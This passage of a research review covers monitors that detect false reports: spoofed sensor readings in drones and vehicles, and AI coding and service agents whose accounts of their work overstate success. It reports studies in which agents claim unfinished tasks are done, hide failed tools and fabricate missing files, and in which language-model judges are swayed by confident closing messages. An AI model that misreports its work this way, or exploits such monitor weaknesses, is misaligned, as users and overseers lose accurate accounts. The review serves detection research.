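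In the drone tests, AVMON detected close to 100 percent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. SAVIOR would have needed a false-alarm rate of over 30 percent to match that detection rate. If the false-alarm rate applies to each check, even 1 percent could mean hundreds of false alarms an hour, as in the corridor example.

AVMON also had fewer false alarms than SAVIOR in simulated wind and rain. The neural network can account for wind and rain only if its training data included them, and Abdo and colleagues warn that its accuracy may drop in completely new conditions. They do not settle what the vehicle should do after an alarm. Replacing the suspect readings with the monitor's own predictions could be dangerous, so they suggest relying on the remaining sensors if possible, and otherwise switching to a safe mode or alerting a person.

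### Checking that sensors perceive the same world

A monitor can also compare sensors that work on different physical principles, since a signal that falsifies one sensor's reading may not affect the other's. For example, a fake satellite signal can change a phone's reported position, but not the acceleration that its motion sensors measure. The monitor can therefore check for cases where the satellite position shows the phone speeding up but the motion sensors register no acceleration. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of defences against fake satellite signals, notes that the limited quality of phone motion sensors may make this comparison difficult.

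Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Reality*, applied the idea to platooning, in which vehicles follow one another closely to save fuel. They put two model cars on a circular track. The rear car followed a line on the floor and stayed about 60 cm behind the front car. It measured the distance and sideways offset to the front car with both a camera and a LIDAR. The Shared Reality monitor subtracted one sensor's values from the other's and added up the differences over time with a cumulative-sum test. Each sensor also had its own SAVIOR monitor to catch sudden changes.

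In one experiment, the researchers added a constant error of between 5 and 60 mm to the car's position. They repeated each test with 11 thresholds, ranging from half to one and a half times the normal one. Shared Reality detected a 5 mm error at all 11 thresholds, while SAVIOR detected it at 5 of them. SAVIOR detected the error at all 11 only when it reached 55 mm. These figures count threshold settings, so they don't show how often either monitor would detect an attack in traffic. Neither monitor raised an alarm when there was no added error, but this is the experiment's only evidence about false alarms, and it comes from a flat track with a clearly marked car ahead.

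A second experiment measured how long detection took when the camera image shifted sideways at different speeds. Shared Reality needed about 6 seconds to detect the slowest shift and 0.17 seconds to detect the fastest. SAVIOR missed the slower shifts but detected the fast ones within 0.07 seconds. Quinonez and colleagues therefore recommend using both. Shared Reality used about 5 percent of the car's computing power, and each SAVIOR monitor used about 3 percent.

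The comparison assumes that both sensors are working within their normal limits. Quinonez and colleagues excluded cases such as a sudden change of light that blinds the camera, which would look like an attack. A disagreement between only two sensors also doesn't show which reading is false, so they programmed the car to stop. If someone alters both sensors in the same way, the monitor raises no alarm, as with a common-cause failure.

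### What a signature proves

Certified control uses signed sensor readings to stop the driving software from inventing LIDAR points. Signing protects readings on the path from the sensor to the monitor, because a changed reading no longer matches its signature. This assumes that the attacker doesn't have the sensor's secret key. A recording of an old reading still has a valid signature, so the signed data must also include the time, and the monitor must check that time against a trusted clock.

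A signature proves where a reading came from, but not that it is accurate. If someone holds a heater next to a thermometer that signs its readings, the monitor receives a genuine reading that doesn't reflect the temperature of the room. Al-Eryani describes a similar problem in phone networks, where a handset can create a radio condition to mislead the network and then report it truthfully. The report passes every security check, and the network responds to it.

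Signatures also don't stop people who have permission to use the system. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the Maroochy water breach in Australia, an insider attack. They argue that such security methods are inadequate on their own because they don't check whether a measurement fits the physical process.

### False reports that no test can expose

Suppose a robot reports that it is 10 m from a wall, and every measurement available to the monitor agrees. The report may be true, or the robot may be 2 m away and someone may have altered all the measurements to match a false report. The monitor receives the same numbers in both cases, so any calculation on them will give the same result. It must either accept the report in both cases and miss the danger in the second, or reject it in both and raise a false alarm in the first.

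Some monitors decide when to take control away from an untrusted program. Al-Eryani proves that when a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce identical measurements, any such monitor that relies on those measurements must either interrupt some safe operation or miss some unsafe operation, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor needs another measurement that would differ between them and that the attacker can't change.

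The same argument applies to a monitor that uses only software agents' messages to judge whether they are trustworthy. Al-Eryani calculates that such a monitor can't tolerate even one manipulated source, however well it detects accidental faults, because an attacker could manipulate all of its evidence.

Many manipulated reports leave traces in the data that better analysis can help find. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, considers machine learning promising for detecting fake satellite signals designed to escape notice. It warns, however, that training data covering the full variety of attacks are scarce and that these methods are hard to test in real flight.

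Even when manipulation leaves a trace in the data, it can continue undetected if the deviations stay below the alarm threshold. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows how engineers can calculate an upper limit on the resulting error before they put a system into use. The limit is for the worst case, in which the attacker controls every sensor but wants to avoid an alarm. The paper then compares this limit with the largest error that ordinary disturbances can cause. If the limit under attack is no higher, a controller that already leaves enough room for ordinary errors will also stay safe under attack.

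If engineers set the alarm threshold high enough to rule out false alarms, the calculated limit under attack is at least as high as the ordinary one, and usually higher. Stafström and colleagues conclude that a guarantee against attack is likely to require accepting some false alarms. Engineers can also leave a larger safety margin, which makes the machine more cautious, or give the measurements less influence on the estimated state. Giving them no influence would make manipulation harmless, but the system would no longer use its sensors.

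The error under attack has no upper limit for a machine that is unstable by itself, such as a robot balancing on two wheels. Such a machine needs a local controller that keeps it stable without relying on the measurements under attack.

### Staying safe when some sensors may be false

A monitor has a better chance when the attacker can reach only some of the sensors. As with faults, a third sensor can settle a disagreement between two others if at most one of the three is false. In general, a monitor can find the true state despite *q* false sensors only if removing any 2*q* sensors would still leave enough to determine that state. For a single quantity that each sensor measures directly, this again requires 2*q* + 1 sensors.

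A monitor only has to establish whether the system is safe, and Al-Eryani shows that this often lets it tolerate more false sources than if it had to work out the system's full state. In an example network, a monitor could tolerate one false source if it had to work out the full state, two if it only had to detect a failure in any one of the network's cells, and three if it only had to track the total load.

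Sources that the attacker can't reach help even more. In the same example, protecting three counters inside the base station raised the number of false sources the monitor could tolerate from two to six. The protected counters were enough to determine the network's state, so all the other sources could be false at once. These figures depend heavily on the network model. Al-Eryani found that a model error of a fraction of a percent could change the calculated number by a factor of three. The full guarantee also assumes noise-free measurements.

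A drone can stay safe even when it can't tell which sensor is false. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses recent sensor readings and commands to list every state the drone could be in, given a limit on the number of false sensors. The filter then changes the planned command as little as possible while keeping the drone safe in every listed state. Suppose a drone must stay within 3 m of a starting point, and one sensor puts it 1.2 m from that point while the other puts it at 2.7 m. The drone has to allow for being at 2.7 m, so it will slow down early even if it is really at 1.2 m. Measurement noise turns each possible position into a small region, and the command has to be safe everywhere in those regions.

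Tan and colleagues prove that this method keeps the system safe under three conditions: the number of false sensors stays within the assumed limit, the noise of the other sensors stays within a known bound, and there is always a command that is safe for every possible state. They say the last condition is hard to verify in general. In their drone tests, they commanded the drone to stop moving whenever the method found no safe command.

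Researchers tested a new safety filter on a real drone, which they flew around a square course with a boundary 3 m from the centre on each side. They altered one of the drone's position readings in four different ways. An ordinary safety filter, which treated the readings as correct, let the drone cross the boundary in three of the four cases. With the new filter, the drone stayed inside in all four, although in one case it kept further from the boundary than necessary. The drone carried two separate sets of sensors, but for this test the second set of readings was a software copy of the first. The experiment therefore didn't show how the new filter handles the ordinary disagreements between two real sets.

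The proof also relies on a simplified linear model of the drone's motion. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extended the method to systems that a linear model doesn't describe well and tested it in a numerical simulation of a vehicle.

Planning for every possible state can make a machine slow or overcautious, so it is useful to work out which sensor is false and stop using it. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection*, do this by updating the probability that each sensor is under attack whenever an alarm sounds or fails to sound. Take a sensor with a 10 percent prior chance of being false, and a monitor that detects 70 percent of false readings and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of true ones. After one alarm, the probability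 that the sensor is false is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61.

A second, unrelated alarm would raise the probability to about 96 percent. But successive alarms are usually related, so the method also accounts for the previous alarm. When a sensor's status remains uncertain, the method can choose a safe movement that should produce different readings depending on whether that sensor is false.

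Andersson and Dán tested this in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. They ran each scenario 50 times. In the longer attacks, every comparison method dropped the pole every time, while theirs failed much less often. The test movements helped most in the two scenarios with attacks on more than one sensor. In one of these, the attack on the motion sensor continued after the attack on the wheel sensor ended. The version with test movements stopped treating the wheel sensor as suspect sooner than the version without them. The method has no proof of safety like the one for the drone filter, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a real machine.

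## Can an AI agent's account of its work be checked against the record of what it did?

A robot's status report is usually a number or a label, which a monitor can compare with a sensor reading. AI agents report in prose, and one report may mix true, false and untested statements. No sensor measures whether such a report is true, but the monitor often has a detailed record of the work the report describes.

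### From a report to separate claims

An agent's trace contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages, and each tool call with its exact inputs and output. For a coding agent, most tool calls search, edit or run code. The tool outputs are the best evidence because other software produced them. The same agent wrote both the report and the messages, including any reasoning in them.

Suppose a coding agent reports: "I fixed the date error in the invoice program and added three tests. All tests pass." The monitor splits the report into claims that can be true or false separately, then searches the trace for evidence about each one.

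| Claim | What the trace contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the invoice program | A successful edit to that file | Supported |
| It added three tests | Two new tests | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | A run of the two new tests, which passed, but no run of the 40 older ones | Not supported |
| The edit fixed the date error | Tests with US dates only, although the user's complaint was about European dates | Not supported |

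The trace contradicts the second claim, so that claim needs a correction. The trace doesn't support the last two, but the older tests may pass and European dates may now work, so those claims need another check, such as running the remaining tests.

Yang and colleagues draw this distinction when they examine individual claims, but they label both kinds "unfaithful." They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent of coding agents' reports, but that figure doesn't measure how many reports contained a falsehood. They count a claim as unfaithful only if it asserts something identifiable that goes beyond the record, so the absence of a test isn't enough on its own.

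Tool outputs are not fully independent of the agent, because the agent chooses the commands. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A monitor can catch this only if it notices the filter or has the full output. Other claims require inspecting the final state directly, because a trace records what the tools returned, not the state afterwards.

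### Which claims coding agents get wrong

To find out what false reports look like in practice, Yang and colleagues searched SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The records had enough detail to classify 339 of these claims, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories.

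| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with the number of claims in each |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work reported as complete (110); promised behaviour missing under some condition (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) |
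| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Right result, wrong object (13); right result, wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category. Two of the authors classified the claims independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.757 across the subtypes. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so the boundaries between subtypes were fairly clear but not sharp.

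Many of the claims accompanied real work. One agent fixed a fault in a program's release process and reported that the fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project). But the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Another agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result was for the previous version of the software.

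The "Done" case shows how an overstated success can survive several checks. A user wanted an agent to update a pull request that took its code from a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent then

1. merged the changes,
2. ran 225 tests, which passed,
3. pushed the result to a new branch in the main project, and
4. reported "Done".

The pull request didn't change, because the new code was in the wrong copy of the project. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried another branch name, which had no effect, then found the mistake and pushed the code to the fork. It then confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new code and had no conflicts.

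A monitor that checked for passing tests or a successful push would have accepted the original report. To reject it, the monitor had to interpret "Done" for this request as meaning that the pull request contained the new code. Git, the program that transfers the code, normally prints the destination of each push, so the monitor could have found the mismatch by comparing that destination with the branch named in the pull request.

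Correcting a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### Errors that users notice

These 339 claims include only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Public complaints also depend on users noticing errors. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, many of them for users of coding agents. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3 percent of the cases, the fourth-largest category. In one post, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later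 found that one hadn't changed.

The 10.3 percent is a share of complaints, not an error rate. People are more likely to post about unusual or frustrating events, and the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures that humans had labeled. Mittal and colleagues use the posts to establish what kinds of failure occur, not how often they occur.

Seventy-three experienced users also rated written examples of the failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. Only about half could recall a specific failure before they read the examples. The participants judged the more severe failures harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than did those who only considered it plausible. These are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't measure what users overlook, but they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on user complaints to find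 the worst errors.

### How often reports go beyond the record

Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, so that the sample wouldn't depend on anyone noticing an error, and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't assess, 435 remained. Of these, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

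One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. This is weaker than having two people label the claims independently, and it doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The kappa of 0.757 applies only to the earlier classification of disputed claims.

The researchers accepted a claim only if the trace supported its full scope, for the right version and under the right conditions. If the relevant evidence was missing, they left the claim unresolved. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the total of 435, so the true share of reports with an unfaithful claim could be higher than 37 percent. The sample comes from developers who chose to log their sessions and publish them with their code, so rates in company projects may differ.

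### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues then built a monitor called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The monitor receives the report and only the part of the trace up to that point. It lists the claims, searches the trace for evidence on each, guided by the four categories of error, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with its reasons. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material with only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

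The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

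FaithDetector caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than the short request. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the short request missed.

FaithDetector added the categories, the step-by-step procedure and the required format all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. They scored only claims with a clear label, but a monitor in daily use will also encounter claims that the trace can't settle, and FaithDetector has no verdict for those.

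One of FaithDetector's false alarms is open to dispute. An agent had run `npm install`, which installs the software packages a project needs, and reported that this had created package-lock.json. The trace showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded in the same folder, but not that the file existed afterwards, so FaithDetector raised an alarm. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file.

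Strictly speaking, FaithDetector's alarm was justified. npm has an option that disables the file, and a command can succeed without producing its usual result, as the operators at Three Mile Island found. But a monitor that required separate confirmation of every routine result would raise too many alarms about true claims.

The more reliable a command is, the more a monitor should trust its usual result. Millions of projects have used npm, which is some reason to trust its usual result, but the monitor could have checked the npm claim just by looking for the file. In another case, an agent added its own code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment, and the same errors returned. New code of this kind needs a test before anyone relies on its result.

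### False success outside software development

Detecting every kind of false claim requires close reading. A narrower check is whether an agent finished the task it claims to have finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false claims of completion, or "false success", in two existing collections of test runs.

In tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, shop or telephone company. They talk to a simulated customer and change a database, and a program then compares the final database with the correct result. The 9,876 runs came from eight models of late 2025 and early 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, two Qwen models, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The AppWorld runs used much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4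 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder).

| Setting | Failed runs | Share with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (tau2-bench) | 393 | 45% |
| Shop (tau2-bench) | 895 | 47% |
| Telephone company (tau2-bench) | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failed runs. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so its 616 false successes are about 6 percent of all runs. The AppWorld figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the collection. In these two, the agent sometimes ended by writing "fail" in a status field. The other two designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so every failed run with a status would have counted as a false success. How often agents report failure therefore depends partly on whether their design lets them.

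The telephone company's rate may be low for a similar reason, since the customer can check the result independently, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. However, tau2-bench has only one setting of this kind, with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. On tau2-bench, it was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen's reasoning tended to include arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

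### Why language-model judges missed false successes

A judge is a second language model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs, with five sets of instructions. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2024 or early 2025.

The study measures them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The measure doesn't depend on where the monitor sets its threshold.

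The best score by any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.58. Telling the judges exactly what the correct result should look like didn't help.

Advani's second comparison, between false successes and honest failures, suggests why. In an honest failure, the agent admitted that it couldn't complete the task. Both groups had failed, so an accurate judge would have found them equally suspicious, and the AUROC would have been about 0.5. It was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge and every set of instructions, which means the judges usually found the honest failures more suspicious. On a suspicion scale from 0 to 1, the three judges examined more closely scored messages that admitted failure 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than messages that claimed success.

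The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. But the wording can't be the whole explanation for their errors, since they did little better when the message was missing.

The AppWorld result is harder to interpret. Advani showed three of the judges a list of each agent's tool calls, asked whether the agent had completed its task, and measured whether the answers separated false successes from honest failures. The best score was 0.54, but every run in this test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative because they show that it found the false successes more convincing than the honest failures, even without a closing message.

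Language models can do better at checking reports than they did in these tests. GPT-6 Astra caught 60 percent of unfaithful claims in response to a one-line request, and 87 percent as part of FaithDetector. That test used a newer model, different traces and a question about individual claims, so it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Can word counts detect false success?

Advani also trained simple text classifiers. One type counts the words and word pairs in a conversation, gives more weight to those found in fewer conversations, and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. The main classifier scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

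When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. The paper unfairly compares that 72 percent with 13 percent for the best judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's runs but almost half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC values avoid this problem because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

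On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95 at separating false successes from honest failures. A monitor could do this perfectly by reading the agent's own status field. The AppWorld test did not cover the difficult task, which is separating false successes from genuine ones.

The tau2-bench result may also be circular. A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and no phrases such as "I cannot". The classifier then learned from the same kind of text. Genuine successes didn't have to match these patterns, so the classifier could have scored well partly by learning the labelling rule.

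Advani offers several checks on this:

- A person who read 200 of the labelled failures agreed with the labels in 91.5 percent of cases.
- Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the classifier's score by only 0.001.
- A classifier trained on everything except the closing message still scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the closing message alone.
- The AppWorld labels came from the status field and a program that tested the result, not from wording.

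The first check supports the labels. The second is weaker than it looks, because removing a few phrases leaves many related ones. The third shows that the closing message isn't the only source of information. The AppWorld check confirms that false success doesn't come only from the labelling rule, but it doesn't test the classifier used on tau2-bench.

The classifiers transferred well to new models but poorly to new subjects. When the training data left out one of the eight models, the average score on that model was 0.91. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or vice versa, scored between 0.66 and 0.70, close to the best judge's score. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier improved to 0.83, while a more complex one got worse.

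This is to be expected, because the method recognises typical wording and never checks whether a particular refund exists. It can help a person choose which conversations to read first, but it can't show which claim is false.

### What agents report when their tools fail

In the studies so far, researchers had to work out afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* by setting tasks that no agent could complete as requested. An honest agent only had to report the problem. They gave 200 such tasks, of five types, to eleven models, from Llama 3.1 (2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025).

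| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Approximate average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files fails | Answers without reporting the failure | 63% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answers without reporting this | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 2.5–90% |
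| The agent has no tool for downloading a file | Doesn't report that the download failed | 72% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report that the download failed | 60% | 0–82.5% |

In the last type of task, agents made up the missing file in about 45 percent of runs, saved it on the computer and presented it as the real one. They could then analyse the fake file as if it were a source. A monitor that checked only whether the file existed would accept the report, but one that checked the trace would find a command that wrote the file and no successful download.

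Other traces contained equally plain signs of trouble. In one, a search returned "No results found!" and the agent still gave a definite answer. A monitor could catch many such cases by requiring the final report to mention any failed step that the answer depends on. The monitor would have to judge which failures matter, because agents often recover from a failed command legitimately.

The researchers used GPT-5 to decide whether each report disclosed the problem, although they also tested GPT-5 itself. It scored 0 percent on files that don't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's efforts to reduce deception in the model. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files, but it labelled them as synthetic, which counted as honest. On the first type of task, it still failed to report the problem in 62.5 percent of runs.

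In further tests on three models, small changes to the instructions led the agents to disclose many more of their failures. Telling them not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced undisclosed failures from 64 to 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83 to 50 percent for Kimi K2 and from 78 to 30 percent for GLM-4.5. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as one of four options, also helped. A fixed format may leave no room for the answer "I couldn't read the file", so developers who want honest reports should include a field for it.

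### Reading the model's internal activations

These monitors all work from text. *MCAIR* instead uses a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. The idea is that, even before the agent writes its report, these numbers may differ depending on whether the report will be honest or false.

At each step of a task, the monitor takes the activations from one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model. It joins three lists into a longer list *z*: the activations from the first step, which reflect the original request, a weighted average over the last two or three steps, and those from the current step. It then calculates

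risk = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*).

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled runs, and the function σ converts the result into a risk between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 0.5.

The researchers trained and tested it on 3,210 runs by three small open models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B). The runs combined Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks with similar tasks the agents could complete. People labelled 940 runs as unfaithful. The other 2,270 were 1,431 genuine successes and 839 honest failures.

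On new tasks, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge on each model's runs. Between 73 and 78 percent of its alarms were correct, and it caught 83 to 88 percent of the unfaithful runs. The monitor may partly be detecting broken tools instead of false reports, because every unfaithful run came from an impossible task and most faithful runs did not.

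The reporting model produces the activations, so they are not independent evidence. They also contain no direct information about whether a file exists or a download succeeded. Their advantage is that the monitor could use them to intervene before the user received a false report, because the average risk during unfaithful runs rose gradually for two of the models and was high from an early stage for the third.

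When the risk is too high, the monitor interrupts the agent and tells it to review its evidence, look for failed tools and disclose any substitute sources. It can also do this before the agent gives its final answer. The table shows how often two of the models gave unfaithful reports with and without these interruptions.

| Model | Instructions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
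| Qwen3-8B | "Don't give up" | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | "Don't give up" | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Report honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average fell from about 57 to 16 percent. The paper's headline reduction of 40.6 percent is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 71 percent. Honest instructions alone produced a good part of the drop with almost no downside, and adding the monitor lowered the average further.

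This test used only impossible tasks, for which the right response to an alarm is always to admit failure, so it doesn't show what happens after a false alarm. An agent that has completed its task might withdraw a true claim when the monitor flags its report as probably unfaithful. Measuring this would require the same interruptions on tasks that the agent can complete.

The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't normally provide. Like the word-count classifiers, it can fail on unfamiliar tasks. When the training data contained no web research tasks, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B on those tasks was 0.498, no better than chance. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers added four labelled examples for each combination of instructions and outcome.

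## How can a monitor tell whether a task reported as finished is finished?

A trace doesn't always show whether a task is finished, so the most direct way to check a claim of completion is to inspect the result. To do this, the monitor needs a list of conditions that are all met only if the task is finished, and a way to test them that doesn't depend on the agent.

### From a task to conditions on the final state

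Suppose a user asks an agent to add 14 events from a downloaded file to a desktop calendar. The task is finished if

- the calendar's own database contains all 14 events,
- each event has the title, date and time given in the file,
- no event appears twice, and
- the events that were already there have not changed.

These conditions describe the calendar, not the agent's steps, so they apply whether the agent typed in the events or wrote a script. To test the last condition, the monitor needs a copy of the calendar from before the work began.

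*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar import that saved only 8 of 14 events, although the copy in the Downloads folder was complete. A monitor that checked only the downloaded file would have accepted the result. An acknowledgement from the calendar program would not have shown that the import was complete either, because a program can accept a command and still skip some items or save them in the wrong place.

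The screen can also be misleading. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula that adds up the cells above it or just the typed number. Both look the same in a screenshot, but only the formula will update when the other cells change. A monitor can tell them apart by reading the saved file. For visual tasks, such as improving a chart's layout, the screen is better evidence than the file.

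The monitor also has to inspect the state at the right time. A bank transfer may take a day to arrive, so a monitor that checks the recipient's account after one minute could reject a true report that the agent had sent the money.

### VIGIL: completing a task and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models recognise that they have finished a physical task. Most tests of household robots give a single success score, so a robot that turns on a lamp and then wanders off can get the same score as one that never finds the lamp. The paper's test, VIGIL, scores the work and the report separately.

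VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with 125 for each of eight types of task. Four types test one skill each: selecting a visible object, approaching one, finding one that is out of view, and reporting an object's state. The other four combine several skills, such as moving an obstacle before using an object. At each step, the model receives one image from the robot's viewpoint and decides whether to move, look around, act on an object or report. It gets no message about whether an action worked. The report ends the episode and includes a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open". A program compares this status with the simulator's record of the actual state.

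Each episode gets two scores:

*W* = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1 and the model ended with a report that matches the final state, and 0 otherwise

The difference between the averages of *W* and *B* is the share of episodes in which the model reached the goal but didn't report it correctly. An honest report of failure scores 0 on both, so *B* doesn't measure honesty. The researchers separately count false reports and episodes in which the model ran out of steps without reporting.

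They tested 20 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | *W* | *B* | Main problem with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False reports in 24.6% of episodes |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False reports in 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report in 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False reports in 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False reports in 69.9% |

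Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao's *B* was more than twice as high. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept sending movement commands. A single success score that required a report would have made InternVL look much worse at the household tasks than it was.

A model can have a small gap between *W* and *B* and still make unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points but made false reports in more than two-thirds of episodes. Its gap was small because it rarely reached the goal and so had few completed tasks to misreport.

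The clearest test of reporting is the task in which the model only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp is on. The simulator sets this state before the episode starts. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8 percent on *W* (116 of 125 episodes) and 72.0 percent on *B* (90 of 125). In 26 of those 116 episodes, the scene met the condition but the model didn't report the state correctly. Guessing would be right half the time if both answers were equally common, so 72 percent is a modest result.

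A monitor should be able to catch many false reports easily by comparing the scene before and after the work. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65 and 88 percent of false claims of success came when the robot had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. The researchers can't tell whether the models misjudged the scene or used "success" as a way to end the episode, but a monitor could reject these claims in either case.

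VIGIL's evaluator can read the state of every object from the simulator, whereas a monitor in a real home would have to measure it. Chen and colleagues also warn that requiring a robot to report may cause some errors that wouldn't occur if it only had to stop.

### Why feedback on actions did not cure false reports

The models might have reported badly because they kept getting stuck and ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the episodes and giving the model two extra signals after each action. One indicated when the object was too far away to use, and the other when something was blocking the model's path. A real robot could get similar signals from its joints and motors. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

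| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
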